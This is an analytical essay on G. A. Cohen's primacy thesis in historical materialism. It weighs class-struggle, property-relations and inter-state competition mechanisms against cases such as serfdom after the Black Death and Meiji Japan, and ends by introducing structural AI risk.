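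The best evidence would be a series of dated sermons with records of how people reacted. From 1549 a stenographer took down Calvin's sermons, and many survive. If Cohen's suggestion is right, a theme should have become more prominent after the burghers welcomed it and faded after they rejected it. Letters and council minutes might show which sermons they liked. Finding that the mature doctrine suited merchants would not be enough, because it might have suited them from the start.

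Some well-known facts already count against the suggestion. Calvin usually preached through whole books of the Bible in order, which limited his choice of subject, though not of emphasis. Geneva expelled him in 1538 after a dispute over church discipline, and when he returned in 1541 he insisted on stricter discipline. The approval of Geneva's merchants can also hardly explain why he wrote at length about predestination, the doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved, in the 1539 edition of his *Institutes*, which appeared while he was in exile in Strasbourg.

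The German sociologist Max Weber gave a rival account in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905), in which predestination is central. Believers could not earn salvation or be sure they had it, so they looked for signs of it in their own lives, and steady, disciplined work seemed to be one. They worked hard and distrusted luxury, so they saved money and put it back into their businesses. On this account, the doctrine developed for religious reasons and its economic effects were unintended.

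Cohen can accept Weber's claim that Calvinism affected business, since a functional explanation needs an effect of that kind. But Weber's account does not show how business in turn affected doctrine. One way to look for that influence is to compare congregations, since Calvinism also took hold among Scottish farmers and Hungarian nobles. If preachers there emphasised much the same themes as in Geneva, the doctrine probably owed more to shared books and theological argument than to its audience. If the emphasis varied with how people made their living, and changed when a preacher moved from one congregation to another, Cohen's suggestion would be much more plausible.

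The two accounts may also be right about different things. Weber took much of his evidence about work and wealth from the seventeenth-century English minister Richard Baxter rather than from Calvin. Baxter spent years preaching to the weavers of Kidderminster, and their reactions could have shaped his practical advice about work even if they had no influence on the doctrine of predestination.

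## Class struggle and rational choice as the mechanism within a society

A preacher can change the emphasis of his sermons within a week, and nobody loses land or power when he does. New relations of production take land, labour or income away from people who usually have soldiers and courts on their side. G. A. Cohen's main account of how such a change could happen therefore combines people's reasons for wanting it with a struggle between classes. It has four links:

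1. The existing relations hold production back.
2. People see that other relations would make them better off.
3. They support the class that is able to bring those relations in.
4. That class wins.

The chain is mostly purposive, because people act on benefits they expect. Levine and Wright compare G. A. Cohen's reasoning to social contract theory. Locke and Rousseau asked what kind of state rational people would agree to if they had none, and Cohen in effect asks what economic structure rational people would choose when goods are scarce. A contract theory only has to show which state is justified, but a theory of history must also show that people got what they would have chosen.

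### Ways of living better

Relations of production can hold the productive forces back only if the forces would otherwise have grown. G. A. Cohen thought they would, because people are intelligent, fairly rational and short of things they want. Joshua Cohen (1982), in a review of *Karl Marx's Theory of History*, attacked this step. As Erik Olin Wright summarises the objection in his lecture notes, *Critiques & Reconstructions of Classical Historical Materialism* (2008), even if people want to escape scarcity, they need not improve production to do so, because conquest or harsher exploitation may benefit them more.

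A lord who wants another hundred sacks of grain a year can drain a marsh, seize a neighbour's village, or make his serfs work for him one more day a week. All three are sensible ways to get grain, but only draining the marsh raises productive power, and it will cost him money for several years before it yields anything. His serfs also have reason to be cautious, since he may take whatever extra they grow. To predict what either side will do, we need to know the relations of production, in this case who controls the land and the labour.

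Levine and Wright make a similar point by asking whose scarcity drives growth. Feudal lords competed for territory and were always short of revenue, retainers and weapons. This gave them a reason to extract more from the peasants and, indirectly, to improve farming. The peasants would probably have given up the slow growth of feudalism to be rid of the lords, but they were in no position to choose. If this is right, feudal relations themselves produced much of the growth under feudalism, which is the kind of explanation G. A. Cohen's premises were meant to avoid.

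Wright replies to Joshua Cohen by weakening the development thesis. Productive power doesn't need a constant drive behind it, as long as it is more likely to advance than to regress. He supposes that ten thousand years ago the chance of a significant advance in any century was 0.1. Leaving regress aside, the chance of no advance in *n* centuries is then 0.9ⁿ:

| Centuries | Chance of no advance |
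|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 0.015 |

(The 2008 notes give 0.35 for four centuries and 0.01 for ten, but these are roughly the figures for ten and forty centuries.) So although a society will probably stagnate in any given century, it is almost certain to make at least one advance in four thousand years, and on average it will make four. If the chance of losing an advance is 0.02 per century, it will lose fewer than one on average over the same period. Wright calls this pattern "sticky downward", since productive power rises slowly and seldom falls.

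This is a good reply to the claim that slow or irregular growth refutes the development thesis. It is a weaker reply to Joshua Cohen, because it assumes the same chance of advance under every economic structure. If the chance under some relations were 0.001 per century, the chance of no advance in forty centuries would be 0.96, and such a society could stagnate for longer than most civilisations have lasted. The relations would then largely determine whether the forces grew.

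Chibber doubts that people's interests favour productivity growth even as much as Wright's argument requires. Wright, Levine and Sober had argued that hardly anyone gains when productivity falls, while somebody always gains from less toil. Chibber accepts that few people want productivity to fall, but argues that rulers may well want to keep it from rising. A new technique can make workers harder to supervise or less dependent on their masters, and a ruling class may prefer a poorer society that it can control. He concludes that the argument gives much stronger support to the claim that societies preserve their productive power than to the claim that they keep increasing it.

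### Serfs who choose capitalism

The economist John Roemer has described how the next links might work at the end of feudalism. Ellen Meiksins Wood (2016) quotes his story to attack it in *History or Technological Determinism?*, an excerpt from her book *Democracy Against Capitalism*. In his story, capitalists set up in business alongside feudal lords and use better techniques, so they can pay workers more than serfs earn. Serfs can now leave to become wage workers, artisans in the towns or independent peasants selling to the new market. Lords and capitalists compete for their labour, and the once hopeless struggle against feudalism begins to succeed.

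Roemer's story explains why better technique might defeat serfdom. However, Wood objects that a serf has land, which feeds him whatever happens to wages or the price of bread. He may not want to exchange it for a higher but uncertain income. Even if he wanted to leave, the lord's power over him consists largely in being able to stop him. Roemer's serfs leave as soon as they get a better offer, so his account of class struggle includes hardly any conflict between serfs and lords.

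Her most serious objection is that Roemer starts with a small capitalist economy and explains how it grew, when he was supposed to explain the transition from feudalism to capitalism. His account might apply to a country whose neighbour is already capitalist, since people there can see what they would be choosing, but it can't explain how the first capitalist economy arose.

Chibber finds the same difficulty in G. A. Cohen's version. People have to know that other relations of production are possible, and those relations have to be available at the time. Once people have adopted a set of relations, some of them gain power from it and will defend it even after a more productive alternative appears. Chibber reports that G. A. Cohen tried to make the choice less demanding in *History, Labour and Freedom* (1988), where people choose the relations that let them work less and needn't care about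 productive power as such. This is easier to believe, but workers may also work less because their new masters find it harder to watch them, in which case productivity need not rise.

### Interest and capacity

Even if most people in a society see a better alternative and want it, they still have to defeat those who benefit from the present arrangement. Levine and Wright distinguish a class's interest in change from its capacity to bring it about, by which they mean its organisation, ideas and material resources. They argue that G. A. Cohen derives capacity from interest without showing how. In Cohen's view, the class that would manage production best attracts allies, while a class unsuited to governing "tend[s] to lack the confidence political hegemony requires". This may be true of some rising classes, but a landlord's tenants can all agree that he is ruining the estate and still lack weapons,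 a meeting place and leaders.

Levine and Wright's example of a society without a capable challenger is imperial China, as Marxists traditionally described it. The officials who ruled it absorbed successful merchants into their own class. The towns had no political independence, and the peasants lived in scattered communities that could not combine against their rulers. The relations of production could hold production back indefinitely because nobody was able to replace them. Many historians now reject this picture of stagnation, since imperial China had busy markets and productive farms. But the argument requires only that such a society is possible, and G. A. Cohen's premises do not rule it out.

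Growth in the productive forces can even weaken the class that is supposed to use it. Marx expected large factories to bring workers together and make them easier to organise. Levine and Wright (1980) note that better transport and telecommunications also let employers divide production among several countries and play workers in one place off against workers in another. Police and armies get better equipment too. A divided labour market, racial conflict and parliamentary politics can all keep workers from acting together, and there is no general reason for any of these to fade as capitalism becomes less useful.

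G. A. Cohen's other answer was that crises make workers more militant. He accepted that revolution is dangerous, and wrote that people attempt it only when a crisis makes its dangers "comparatively tolerable". But this is hard to reconcile with his own complaint about advanced capitalism, which is that it uses its productivity to turn out ever more goods when it could give people more free time. Workers who have plenty of goods but too little leisure have a grievance, but perhaps not one that they would risk prison for.

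Even if the benefits of a revolution greatly exceed its costs, it also faces what economists call the free-rider problem, in which people can enjoy the result of a common effort without contributing to it. Suppose that a successful revolt would be worth 100 days of work to each of 1,000 serfs, that joining takes each of them 5 days, and that each person who joins raises the probability of success by 0.001. If they all join, they are certain to win, and each is 95 days better off. But a serf who considers only his own gain will see that joining takes 5 days and adds only 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 days to his expected benefit, so he stays at home. If the others reason the same way, there is no revolt, although they all want it to succeed.

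Peasants and workers have nevertheless revolted many times, so something must often overcome this problem. Neighbours can shame or punish those who stay at home. Levine and Wright suggest that people also fight to express anger, loyalty or conviction, which they can't do by letting others fight. A lost war can make revolt easier by weakening the state's army. These explanations are plausible, but they have little to do with which relations of production would be best for growth. Villagers loyal to one another may fight just as hard for small farms that will hold production back.

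A defender could reply that if productive power is a little greater at each crisis, the class that could use it might be more likely to succeed each time. Chibber compares this argument with the rise of the welfare state. As workers became better organised, welfare legislation became more likely, because workers wanted it and organisation gave them the power to press for it. No similar connection exists between productive power and new relations of production. Better techniques increase the surplus, but the existing rulers may collect it and spend it on defending the old order.

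### Property relations first

The historian Robert Brenner argues that property relations and class conflict explain the growth of the productive forces, which reverses G. A. Cohen's order of explanation. Brenner's argument became widely known through a 1976 article on farming in pre-industrial Europe, published in *Past & Present*. Wood developed the argument into a general account of Marx's theory, and this account is often called Political Marxism.

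Brenner starts from what he calls "rules for reproduction", the strategies people have to follow to keep their place in a given economic structure. A peasant who has secure possession of his land can feed his family without selling anything. Specialising in one crop for the market might raise his income, but a bad harvest or a fall in prices could then leave him hungry, so he grows a bit of everything. His lord can't easily make him farm better, and usually gains more by spending his income on armed men, who can extract more from the peasants and take land from other lords. Both behave reasonably, and productive power grows slowly as a result.

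A farmer's incentives change when he has to compete for his land. Suppose a tenant pays ten shillings an acre and his lease is about to expire. If a neighbour with a better crop rotation offers twelve, the tenant must raise his yields enough to match the offer or lose the farm. This is true even if he is no greedier or cleverer than a peasant with secure land. Wood distinguishes a market that offers opportunities from one that people depend on for survival. Trade and towns had existed for thousands of years without making farmers continually improve their methods.

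On this view, nobody needs to have chosen capitalism for its productivity. Chibber explains that Brenner sees transitions before capitalism as unintended results of people's attempts to defend the property they already had. Wood accepts that capitalism develops the productive forces faster than any earlier system, but she denies that this is why it arose. She therefore needs only a mechanism by which capitalism produces growth, whereas G. A. Cohen also needs one by which that growth explains why capitalism exists.

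### Serfdom after the Black Death

Brenner's main evidence is what happened to serfdom in different parts of Europe. The Black Death reached the Mediterranean ports in 1347 and killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people by 1351. With fewer workers and plenty of empty land, peasants could press for better terms, but lords also had a stronger reason to stop them from leaving. The labour shortage alone therefore doesn't determine which side will prevail.

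In 1351, the English Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers to hold wages at their pre-plague level and keep workers from moving. A large revolt in 1381 failed, but villeinage, the English form of serfdom, had nearly disappeared by 1500. French peasants generally kept hereditary rights to their land, and the crown had some interest in protecting them from their lords because it taxed them.

East of the river Elbe, the law moved in the opposite direction. In 1496 the Polish parliament severely restricted peasants' right to leave their villages, and in 1520 it set a minimum of one day's unpaid labour a week. Russia's law code of 1497 allowed peasants to leave only in the two weeks around St George's Day in November. The code of 1649 removed the time limit on recovering runaways and so bound peasants to their lords permanently.

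According to Brenner, the balance of power between lords and peasants explains the difference. Eastern lords were strong enough to impose serfdom, and French lords were too weak to take back the peasants' land. As Chibber summarises the argument, English lords couldn't restore serfdom, but they did prevent peasants from gaining full rights to the soil, partly because so many tenants had been villeins. The lords could therefore turn much of the land into leaseholds, and tenants had to compete for them. English capitalism began as a result of this struggle, though neither side had intended it.

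If this is right, it undermines the idea that people select relations of production for their productivity. Farmers in all three regions used broadly similar ploughs, animals and crops, yet they ended up with different property relations. The eastern lords also won, even though the relations they imposed were probably worse for long-run growth. This supports Levine and Wright's view that capacity can decide the outcome against most people's interest in better production.

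Historians now dispute much of the comparison, beginning with whether the shocks were similar. Adam Izdebski and colleagues (2022) compared pollen from 261 sites across Europe and found that farming shrank sharply after the plague in places such as Scandinavia and France, but continued or expanded in Poland and the Baltic countries. Crops are only an indirect sign of how many people died, but the pollen evidence is a reason to doubt that Poland suffered as badly as the West.

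The timing is another difficulty. Poland's main laws came about 150 years after the plague, when its population was growing and its landlords were beginning to sell large amounts of grain to the Netherlands through Gdańsk. Some historians therefore give more weight to exports, which made unpaid labour more valuable to the lords. But exports may better explain why lords wanted this labour than how they were able to impose it. Brenner attributed their ability to do so partly to weak village communities in the east, where lords had organised much of the settlement. Heide Wunder replied in 1978 that villages in eastern Germany had strong communal institutions too.

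Markus Cerman argues in *Villagers and Lords in Eastern Europe, 1300–1800* (2012) that historians have exaggerated the contrast between eastern and western Europe. Conditions in the east varied widely, and many villagers had fairly secure rights to land and took part in markets. For England, Mark Bailey argues in *The Decline of Serfdom in Late Medieval England* (2014) that villeinage decayed quickly after the plague, mainly because tenants could move or bargain when land was plentiful, and he gives open conflict a smaller role. Robert Allen's *Enclosure and the Yeoman* (1992) credits small farmers with much of the rise in English yields during the seventeenth century, which makes it doubtful that growth depended on large capitalist farms.

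These findings make Brenner's comparison much less like an experiment in which only the balance of power differed, but they give little support to G. A. Cohen's chain. If tenants left their manors because other lords offered them land on better terms, self-interest is enough to explain their choice, without supposing that they backed a class because it would raise England's productive power.

### How Cohen's defenders answer

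G. A. Cohen can say that much of the comparison lies outside his theory, which makes no claim about the order of precapitalist forms. So the fact that Poland tightened serfdom while France let it lapse doesn't refute him. But the theory is supposed to explain England's transition to capitalism, and a level of productive development that England shared with its neighbours can't by itself explain why capitalism appeared first in England.

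Olya Murphy (2022), in *History, Politics and Theory in the Great Divergence Debate and World History*, defends him more broadly, although she finds the Political Marxists' account of the rise of capitalism the most convincing available. She thinks the two theories answer different questions. Brenner explains why capitalism began in England and why it makes productivity grow so fast, while G. A. Cohen explains why productive power tends to grow throughout history, which Brenner leaves unexplained.

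Murphy's defence relies on G. A. Cohen's distinction between where a tendency comes from and what it needs in order to operate. A child's tendency to grow doesn't come from any particular kind of family, though no child grows without somebody to feed it. In the same way, the productive forces can have a tendency to grow that doesn't come from any particular economic structure, even though they always grow through one. Centuries of stagnation under serfdom would then show only that a bad environment can suppress the tendency. Murphy adds that Wood herself finds it "indisputable" that productive forces have developed over the very long run, and that Brenner expects some technical progress even before capitalism.

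These concessions help the development thesis. But even if productive power has its own tendency to grow, defenders of the primacy thesis must still show that this tendency determines which property relations survive. Murphy answers that class struggle can be the mechanism, and that Brenner's history is compatible with this. She is right that class struggle could in principle favour the more productive relations. However, a mechanism for the primacy thesis has to make those relations more likely to survive, and in Brenner's account the outcome depends on how lords and peasants were organised.

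Murphy's criticism of the Political Marxists is stronger. They concentrate on who controlled the land and leave little room for the influence of science, military technology and manufacturing on the rest of the economy. She also objects to Wood's refusal to look for the beginnings of capitalism within feudalism, because if no elements of capitalism existed beforehand, England would have had to become capitalist overnight. An account that included the influence of science, military technology and manufacturing might give the productive forces a larger part in the origin of capitalism, but someone would still have to show how these forces affected the struggle over property.

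Roemer responds to Brenner that capitalism eventually spread to the rest of Europe, regardless of where it began. Wood replies that it may have spread because capitalism, once it exists, has an unusual power to expand. We can't infer from its spread that a general law of technical progress had been operating all along.

In the east, the rulers of Prussia and Russia themselves abolished serfdom after losing to foreign powers. This fits neither the four-link chain nor a simple story of peasant victory. Prussia announced the abolition of serfdom in October 1807, a year after Napoleon had destroyed its army at Jena. Russia freed its serfs in 1861, five years after it lost the Crimean War to Britain, France and their allies. Peasant unrest and debts also worried both governments.

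## Competition between societies as the mechanism

Prussia and Russia freed their serfs after losing wars, and their rulers worried about foreign armies as well as the people who worked the land. In *International Competition in Historical Materialism* (1990), Christopher Bertram gave pressure from other societies a central place in Marx's theory. He points out that Marxists have usually explained how one form of society changes into another by what happens inside it, although they knew that techniques and institutions also spread across borders.

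On this view, a society whose relations of production hold back growth falls behind its rivals and has less to spend on soldiers and ships. Eventually a rival conquers it, takes over its land or trade, or alarms its rulers so much that they copy the rival's institutions. In each case the more productive relations spread because they are more productive.

G. A. Cohen's account of change within one society requires a great many people to see that other relations of production would serve them better, and then to defeat the people in power. Bertram's account requires neither, because a foreign army or a frightened king can abolish serfdom without a revolt by the serfs, and people can copy a neighbour's economic structure instead of imagining an untried one. But some society must first have acquired the better relations for another reason.

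Alan Carling, in *Analytical Marxism and Historical Materialism* (1993), tries to supply that reason by analogy with Darwinian biology, which explains separately how new species arise and which of them last. In his account of history, class struggle produces new relations of production, and competition then determines which of them last. He calls Cohen's position "Intentional Primacy", because it relies on people deliberately choosing productive relations, and contrasts it with the "competitive primacy" that would result from rivalry.

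To explain the origin of capitalism, Carling borrows Brenner's comparison of England, France and eastern Europe. As Chibber explains, Carling treats them as three types of feudalism that could exist side by side because Europe had no single ruler. From time to time the population collapsed, and the struggle that followed could change one type into another. The English type was the most likely to turn into capitalism, and with enough collapses it eventually would.

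A breakthrough that comes "sooner or later" may take a long time. If each collapse gave capitalism a one in five chance, the chance of at least one breakthrough would be 89 per cent after ten collapses but only 36 per cent after two, and medieval Europe had one collapse on the scale of the Black Death.

### Elimination, conquest and imitation

A mechanism for the primacy thesis requires that alternative property relations exist, that production affects which of them last, that they can be passed on, and that the process is fast enough. Elimination, conquest and imitation each have difficulty meeting a different one of these requirements.

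Elimination is the closest to natural selection. A society disappears along with its relations of production, and another society fills the space. This can happen without anyone understanding why one society outlasted the other. But elimination is slow, as the earlier numerical example suggested. In 1995 the anthropologists Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated that small groups in New Guinea broke up or died out at rates ranging from about 2 to 31 per cent per generation, mostly after wars with their neighbours. They concluded that a custom which helped groups to survive would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. The process would probably take longer among kingdoms and empires, because they are larger and fewer.

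The best-documented large-scale case of one kind of society eliminating another is the spread of farming. Ancient DNA shows that farmers of Anatolian ancestry moved across Europe from about 6500 BC and largely displaced the foragers. Farming feeds many more people per square kilometre, so the farmers had an advantage in numbers. But Cohen measures productive power by how little labour people need to meet their basic needs, and by that measure farming may have been less productive than foraging. Mark Dyble and colleagues found in 2019 that among the Agta of the Philippines, people who had taken up farming and other work outside foraging worked about 30 hours a week, while those who mainly foraged worked about 20. If early farmers also worked longer than foragers, competition favoured the way of life that supported more people, even though it required more work from each of them.

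Conquest can be much faster, but only if the more productive society wins and then changes how the losers produce. Chibber doubts that either usually happens. An army's strength depends on the total resources a ruler can collect, as well as on tactics, morale and organisation. Suppose a kingdom of one million people produces a surplus of 30 sacks of grain per head, and an empire of ten million produces 10. The kingdom is three times as productive but has 30 million sacks to use for war, against the empire's 100 million. Carling himself concedes that a "large and lumbering empire at a low technical level" might defeat a smaller and more advanced rival.

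Conquerors have often left the existing system of production unchanged. In 1279 the Mongols completed their conquest of Song China, whose farms and workshops were far more productive than anything on the steppe. They left most Chinese landlords and peasants in place and taxed them. In notes from 1857, Marx wrote that conquerors may impose their own way of producing, as the English did in Ireland, or leave the old one intact and take tribute, as the Turks and Romans did. He added that the two ways of producing sometimes combine into something new.

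The French armies that occupied parts of Germany after 1792 are a better example for Carling, because they abolished serfdom, guilds and many of the nobility's privileges. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found in *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (2011) that the areas with the most thorough French reforms had faster urban growth in the second half of the nineteenth century. Other economic historians have disputed how much of that growth the reforms explain. The case shows that an army can transmit property relations, but France owed its victories to mass conscription and good generals as well as to its economy.

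Imitation is the fastest of the three, since a government can copy a law in a year. However, Chibber points out that by imitating another society, a ruling class would dismantle the relations its own power depends on. It may also lack the means to imitate, or try to copy one thing and produce another.

Rulers can get round the first difficulty by compensating the losers. Under a Prussian edict of 1811, peasants could free their farms from labour dues by giving up a third or half of the land to their lord. Russia's former serfs owed the state payments over 49 years for the land they received, while the state paid their lords in advance. The landowners kept much of their wealth, which made reform easier to accept, but the new relations only partly matched those of the admired rival. Russian peasants remained tied to their communes, which could stop them from leaving. Copying of this kind is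 quick, but it may change the relation of production being copied.

### Dafoe's mechanism for technological determinism

The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a similar mechanism in 2015 for technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society accordingly. Most historians and sociologists of technology had rejected this view. When they studied how people developed the bicycle or the aeroplane, they found competing ideas, dead ends and choices that could have gone differently, with no evidence that technology itself had forced anyone's decisions.

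Dafoe thought that determinists and their critics could both be right, but about different scales. A village can choose among several ploughs, and an inventor among several designs. The choice is narrower over centuries and across continents, because groups that adopt more effective techniques gain wealth and military strength, and other groups have to follow them or lose their resources. He called this mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Determinists had described the large patterns without convincingly explaining what caused them, and he proposed competition as the explanation.

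Dafoe, by then at Google DeepMind, restated the idea in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He answered the old objection to determinism, that technology only opens a door and people are free not to enter, by saying that military and economic competition "forces us through". He now described selection at several levels. In his account, local habits and ideas settle small matters, but any way of life that spreads needs resources, so it faces economic competition and eventually a hostile neighbour. He put the natural environment at the top level, since a society can defeat all its rivals and still ruin its own soil.

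Dafoe also defended the earlier determinists with an analogy that Cohen might have liked. Some scientists who study waves explain them by wind, and others by falling rocks. A third group notices that water all over the world rises and falls with the position of the moon, but can't explain why. The others would be wrong to dismiss this pattern just because nobody knew the mechanism, though not knowing it would still be a problem. However, tides repeat every day on thousands of coasts, so an observer could be confident of the pattern long before Newton explained it, whereas world history has had far fewer repetitions.

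Wars are rare in most people's lives, which may be why close studies of inventors seldom mention them. Dafoe explains this by vicarious selection, in which people test an idea in advance so that they can reject it before it fails in practice. Aircraft designers put a model wing in a wind tunnel instead of building a series of planes to see which ones crash. Governments can likewise imagine being defeated and reform before it happens. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a historian could attribute almost any reform to a threat that somebody might have foreseen. The historian would need letters, speeches or budgets showing that the threat mattered to the people who made the decision.

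Dafoe's example of Britain's electricity grid illustrates the problem. He says that Britain kept small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local government, until the cost became excessive in the Second World War and it adopted a national grid. But in 1926 Parliament had already set up a board to build the grid, and much of it was running by the mid-1930s. Ordinary savings on electricity may explain more of this change than war does.

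### Guns and carts

If Dafoe is right, a society can do without a useful technique only while its rivals leave it alone. His main example is Japan. Portuguese traders brought firearms there in 1543, during a long period of civil war, and Japanese armies were soon using them in large numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers who took power in 1603, ended the wars and took control of gun-making. According to Dafoe, they paid the gunsmiths not to make guns until Japan lost the technology altogether.

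This is an exaggeration. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) shows that villagers owned many guns, which they used against animals that ate their crops. Japan kept its guns but largely stopped improving them. European armies moved on to flintlocks and then percussion rifles, while most Japanese guns were still matchlocks, fired with a smouldering cord. Because Japan was at peace at home and surrounded by sea, it could fall behind for two centuries with little harm.

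Elsewhere, competition eliminated a useful technique. Carts nearly vanished from the Middle East and North Africa between about the third and seventh centuries, and did not become common again until the nineteenth. Richard Bulliet explains in *The Camel and the Wheel* (1975) that pack camels were cheaper. They needed no roads and little wood, and one man could lead several of them. A Roman price edict of 301 set the cost of moving goods by camel about a fifth below the cost by wagon. The change was an improvement for merchants, though it would count as a decline if societies were ranked by whether they used the wheel.

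Both cases are compatible with Dafoe's theory. Japan's neglect of firearms would count against it only if strong rivals had threatened the country all along, and the loss of the cart only if carts had been the better way to carry goods.

### Japan after 1853

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships, two of them steamers. He demanded that Japan open its ports to American ships and promised to come back for an answer. He returned the following year with a larger fleet, and the shogunate signed a treaty. In 1858 it accepted further treaties that opened more ports to trade and limited the tariffs Japan could charge.

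Japan first responded to foreign rivalry by buying weapons. The shogunate opened a naval school at Nagasaki in 1855, and both it and the stronger regional lords acquired steamships and modern rifles. The lords still taxed their own domains and paid the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, stipends drawn largely from the peasants' rice. If foreign rivalry affected only armaments, change might have stopped at these military reforms.

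In 1868, however, samurai from a few western domains overthrew the shogunate in the emperor's name. Western warships had bombarded the two leading domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, a few years earlier. The new government abolished all the domains in 1871 and legalized the sale of farmland the following year. In 1873 it introduced conscription and a land tax, which owners paid in money at 3 per cent of the land's assessed value. By 1876 it had replaced the samurai's stipends with government bonds.

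These were changes in the relations of production. Lords and samurai lost their claim on the harvest. Landowners could now openly sell or mortgage their land, and could lose it if they failed to pay. Tenants farmed a little over a quarter of the land in the early 1870s and about 45 per cent by 1908.

The reformers' motives are unusually well documented. Their slogan was "rich country, strong army", and about half of the government's leaders spent most of two years touring the United States and Europe to see how rich countries worked. The reformers could not finance a national army while some 270 lords collected their own taxes and a large part of the revenue went to stipends. Foreign rivalry therefore gave them a reason to change who controlled the land and its product.

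The case leaves some doubt about how much competition explains. Japanese villagers had been transferring land for generations by mortgaging it and then failing to repay, so the law of 1872 partly recognised an existing practice. Foreign pressure may have done more to remove the lords than to create private landowners. The reformers also acted deliberately, so Elster could say that their intentions explain the result. Bertram could reply that they would not have had those intentions if Western economies had been no more productive than Japan's. He would be right, but the explanation then depends as much on well-informed rulers as on competition.

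By comparison, Chinese officials began building arsenals and shipyards in the 1860s, after defeats by Britain and France, but left landownership and the examination system that selected officials largely unchanged. When foreign merchants opened a short railway near Shanghai in 1876, the authorities bought it and tore it up the next year. By 1894 China had a few hundred kilometres of track and Japan more than 3,000. The two countries went to war that year and Japan won, as one would expect if modern weapons are not enough without wider economic change. But China was also much larger and harder to govern, and it was recovering from the Taiping war of 1850–64, which had killed tens of millions of people. Comparing only these two countries can't separate the effects of these differences.

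### Two centuries of machines

Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, looked for the effect of rivalry in a much larger set of cases. They note that new technology nearly always hurts somebody. Established firms lobby against it, and a government that feels safe may give in to them. The government has more reason to resist if it fears a foreign challenge, because backwardness is then more dangerous.

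In their model, a country gets into a dispute with probability *p*, and its opponent's strength lies between −*γ* and *γ*, with every value equally likely. Extra technology matters mainly against opponents of roughly equal strength, because it won't change the outcome against a much stronger or weaker one. Such opponents are rarer when *γ* is larger. Milner and Solstad therefore measure competition by *p*/*γ*, and they prove that a government's support for new technology rises with this ratio.

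To test this, they followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each year they also calculated how concentrated power was among the world's states, using shares of population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. They take a more even spread of power as a sign of stronger competition.

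Milner and Solstad found that technology spread faster when power was less concentrated. With average concentration, the number of machines or other units per person grew by 4.26 per cent a year. When concentration was one standard deviation lower, it grew by about 5.6 per cent. Over ten years, these rates produce total growth of 52 per cent and 72 per cent. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. When they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict, the effect was about 20 per cent larger.

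The main test's count of more than 80,000 observations is misleading because every country has the same concentration score in a given year, which leaves fewer than 190 scores. These scores change slowly, so other things that changed slowly over the same two centuries could explain part of the result. When Milner and Solstad accounted for the world's average level of democracy in their yearly figures, the estimated effect of concentration fell by about a third but remained clear.

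They also describe how Sweden came to fund its railways. Its parliament had rejected proposals for state funding for more than 25 years. Private attempts failed, large landowners feared that industry would weaken them politically, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and parliament soon agreed to pay. The politician Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw the financing, compared railways to fortifications. People had known for years that railways could move troops, but the war made that argument more urgent. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15 per cent of its government revenue on railways.

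Milner and Solstad count machines and leave out management, education and other institutions. Their results therefore support the claim that rivalry helps the productive forces grow, but don't show whether rivalry selects relations of production. The results also pose a problem for Cohen's attempt to explain that growth by general facts about people, because if growth also depends on how evenly power is divided among states, its causes are partly political.

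### Rivalry and the primacy thesis

Seventy years after Russia freed its serfs, Stalin told his country that it was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up. He responded to foreign rivalry with state-owned industry and collective farms, whereas Japan's reformers had confirmed private landownership. Collectivisation was a disaster for farming. Millions starved, and the number of cattle fell by nearly half within a few years. But it let the state take grain from the countryside to feed the towns and pay for machinery, and in 1945 the Soviet Union was on the winning side. The government's ability to direct resources to heavy industry and the army helped it succeed against foreign rivals, even though its farms were producing less.

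A defender can answer that the Soviet economy eventually fell behind. That may be true, but competition selects property relations only crudely if it takes 60 years and the result also depends on nuclear weapons, oil prices and political decisions.

The record of past winners can also mislead. The blogger criticalmaas points out in *No True Scotland* that states sometimes lost to rivals who lacked their technology, such as the Sea Peoples, who raided the kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BC. If a historian calls the survivors productive because they survived, she will always find that productive societies win. She needs a separate measure of what each society could produce before the contest began.

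Competition also requires rival societies. Carling assumes that Europe remained politically divided, but his theory doesn't explain why. A single empire ruling the whole region could have kept unproductive relations for centuries without facing a better-equipped neighbour. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined a good deal in modern times, though fear of a rival can still push governments to reform.

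The productive forces have some influence on rivalry between societies. The sea protected Japan until other countries had steamships, so the growth of the productive forces elsewhere ended its isolation. But better ships only bring societies into contact, which doesn't guarantee that they will keep competing. Ships can help several states threaten one another, or help one state conquer the rest and end the competition. Geography and politics therefore help determine whether the productive forces can select relations of production.

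Competition could still support the primacy thesis in a limited form. Suppose the productive forces have reached a level at which capitalism is far more productive than its rivals. If other societies adopt it or submit to it for that reason, its effect on production explains why those societies have it. This is a functional explanation with a feedback loop, and it fits Japan fairly well and Prussia to some extent.

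Competition between societies doesn't explain why England became capitalist, since no capitalist rival was pressing England to change. Chibber adds that capitalism's lead over other economies was unprecedented, so its spread is weak evidence about contests between earlier societies, whose productive power differed much less. Carling settles for a bias in history, "weaker than a tendency but considerably stronger than nothing at all". Cohen's thesis was about economic structures in general. To extend the competitive account that far, historians would have to find earlier cases in which one set of property relations displaced another because it raised output, and surviving records of harvests, taxes and landholding are seldom good enough to identify them.

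## Whether arguments about structural AI risk face the same demand

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect competition to reshape institutions in the coming decades, much as Bertram and Carling thought it had in the past. They write about structural AI risk, which arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions and doesn't require a malfunction or a malicious user. Suppose every bank lets software approve its loans because software is cheaper than loan officers. The software may work as intended, but after twenty years hardly anyone may know how to judge a borrower, and a bank that wanted to bring back loan officers might lose its customers to cheaper rivals.

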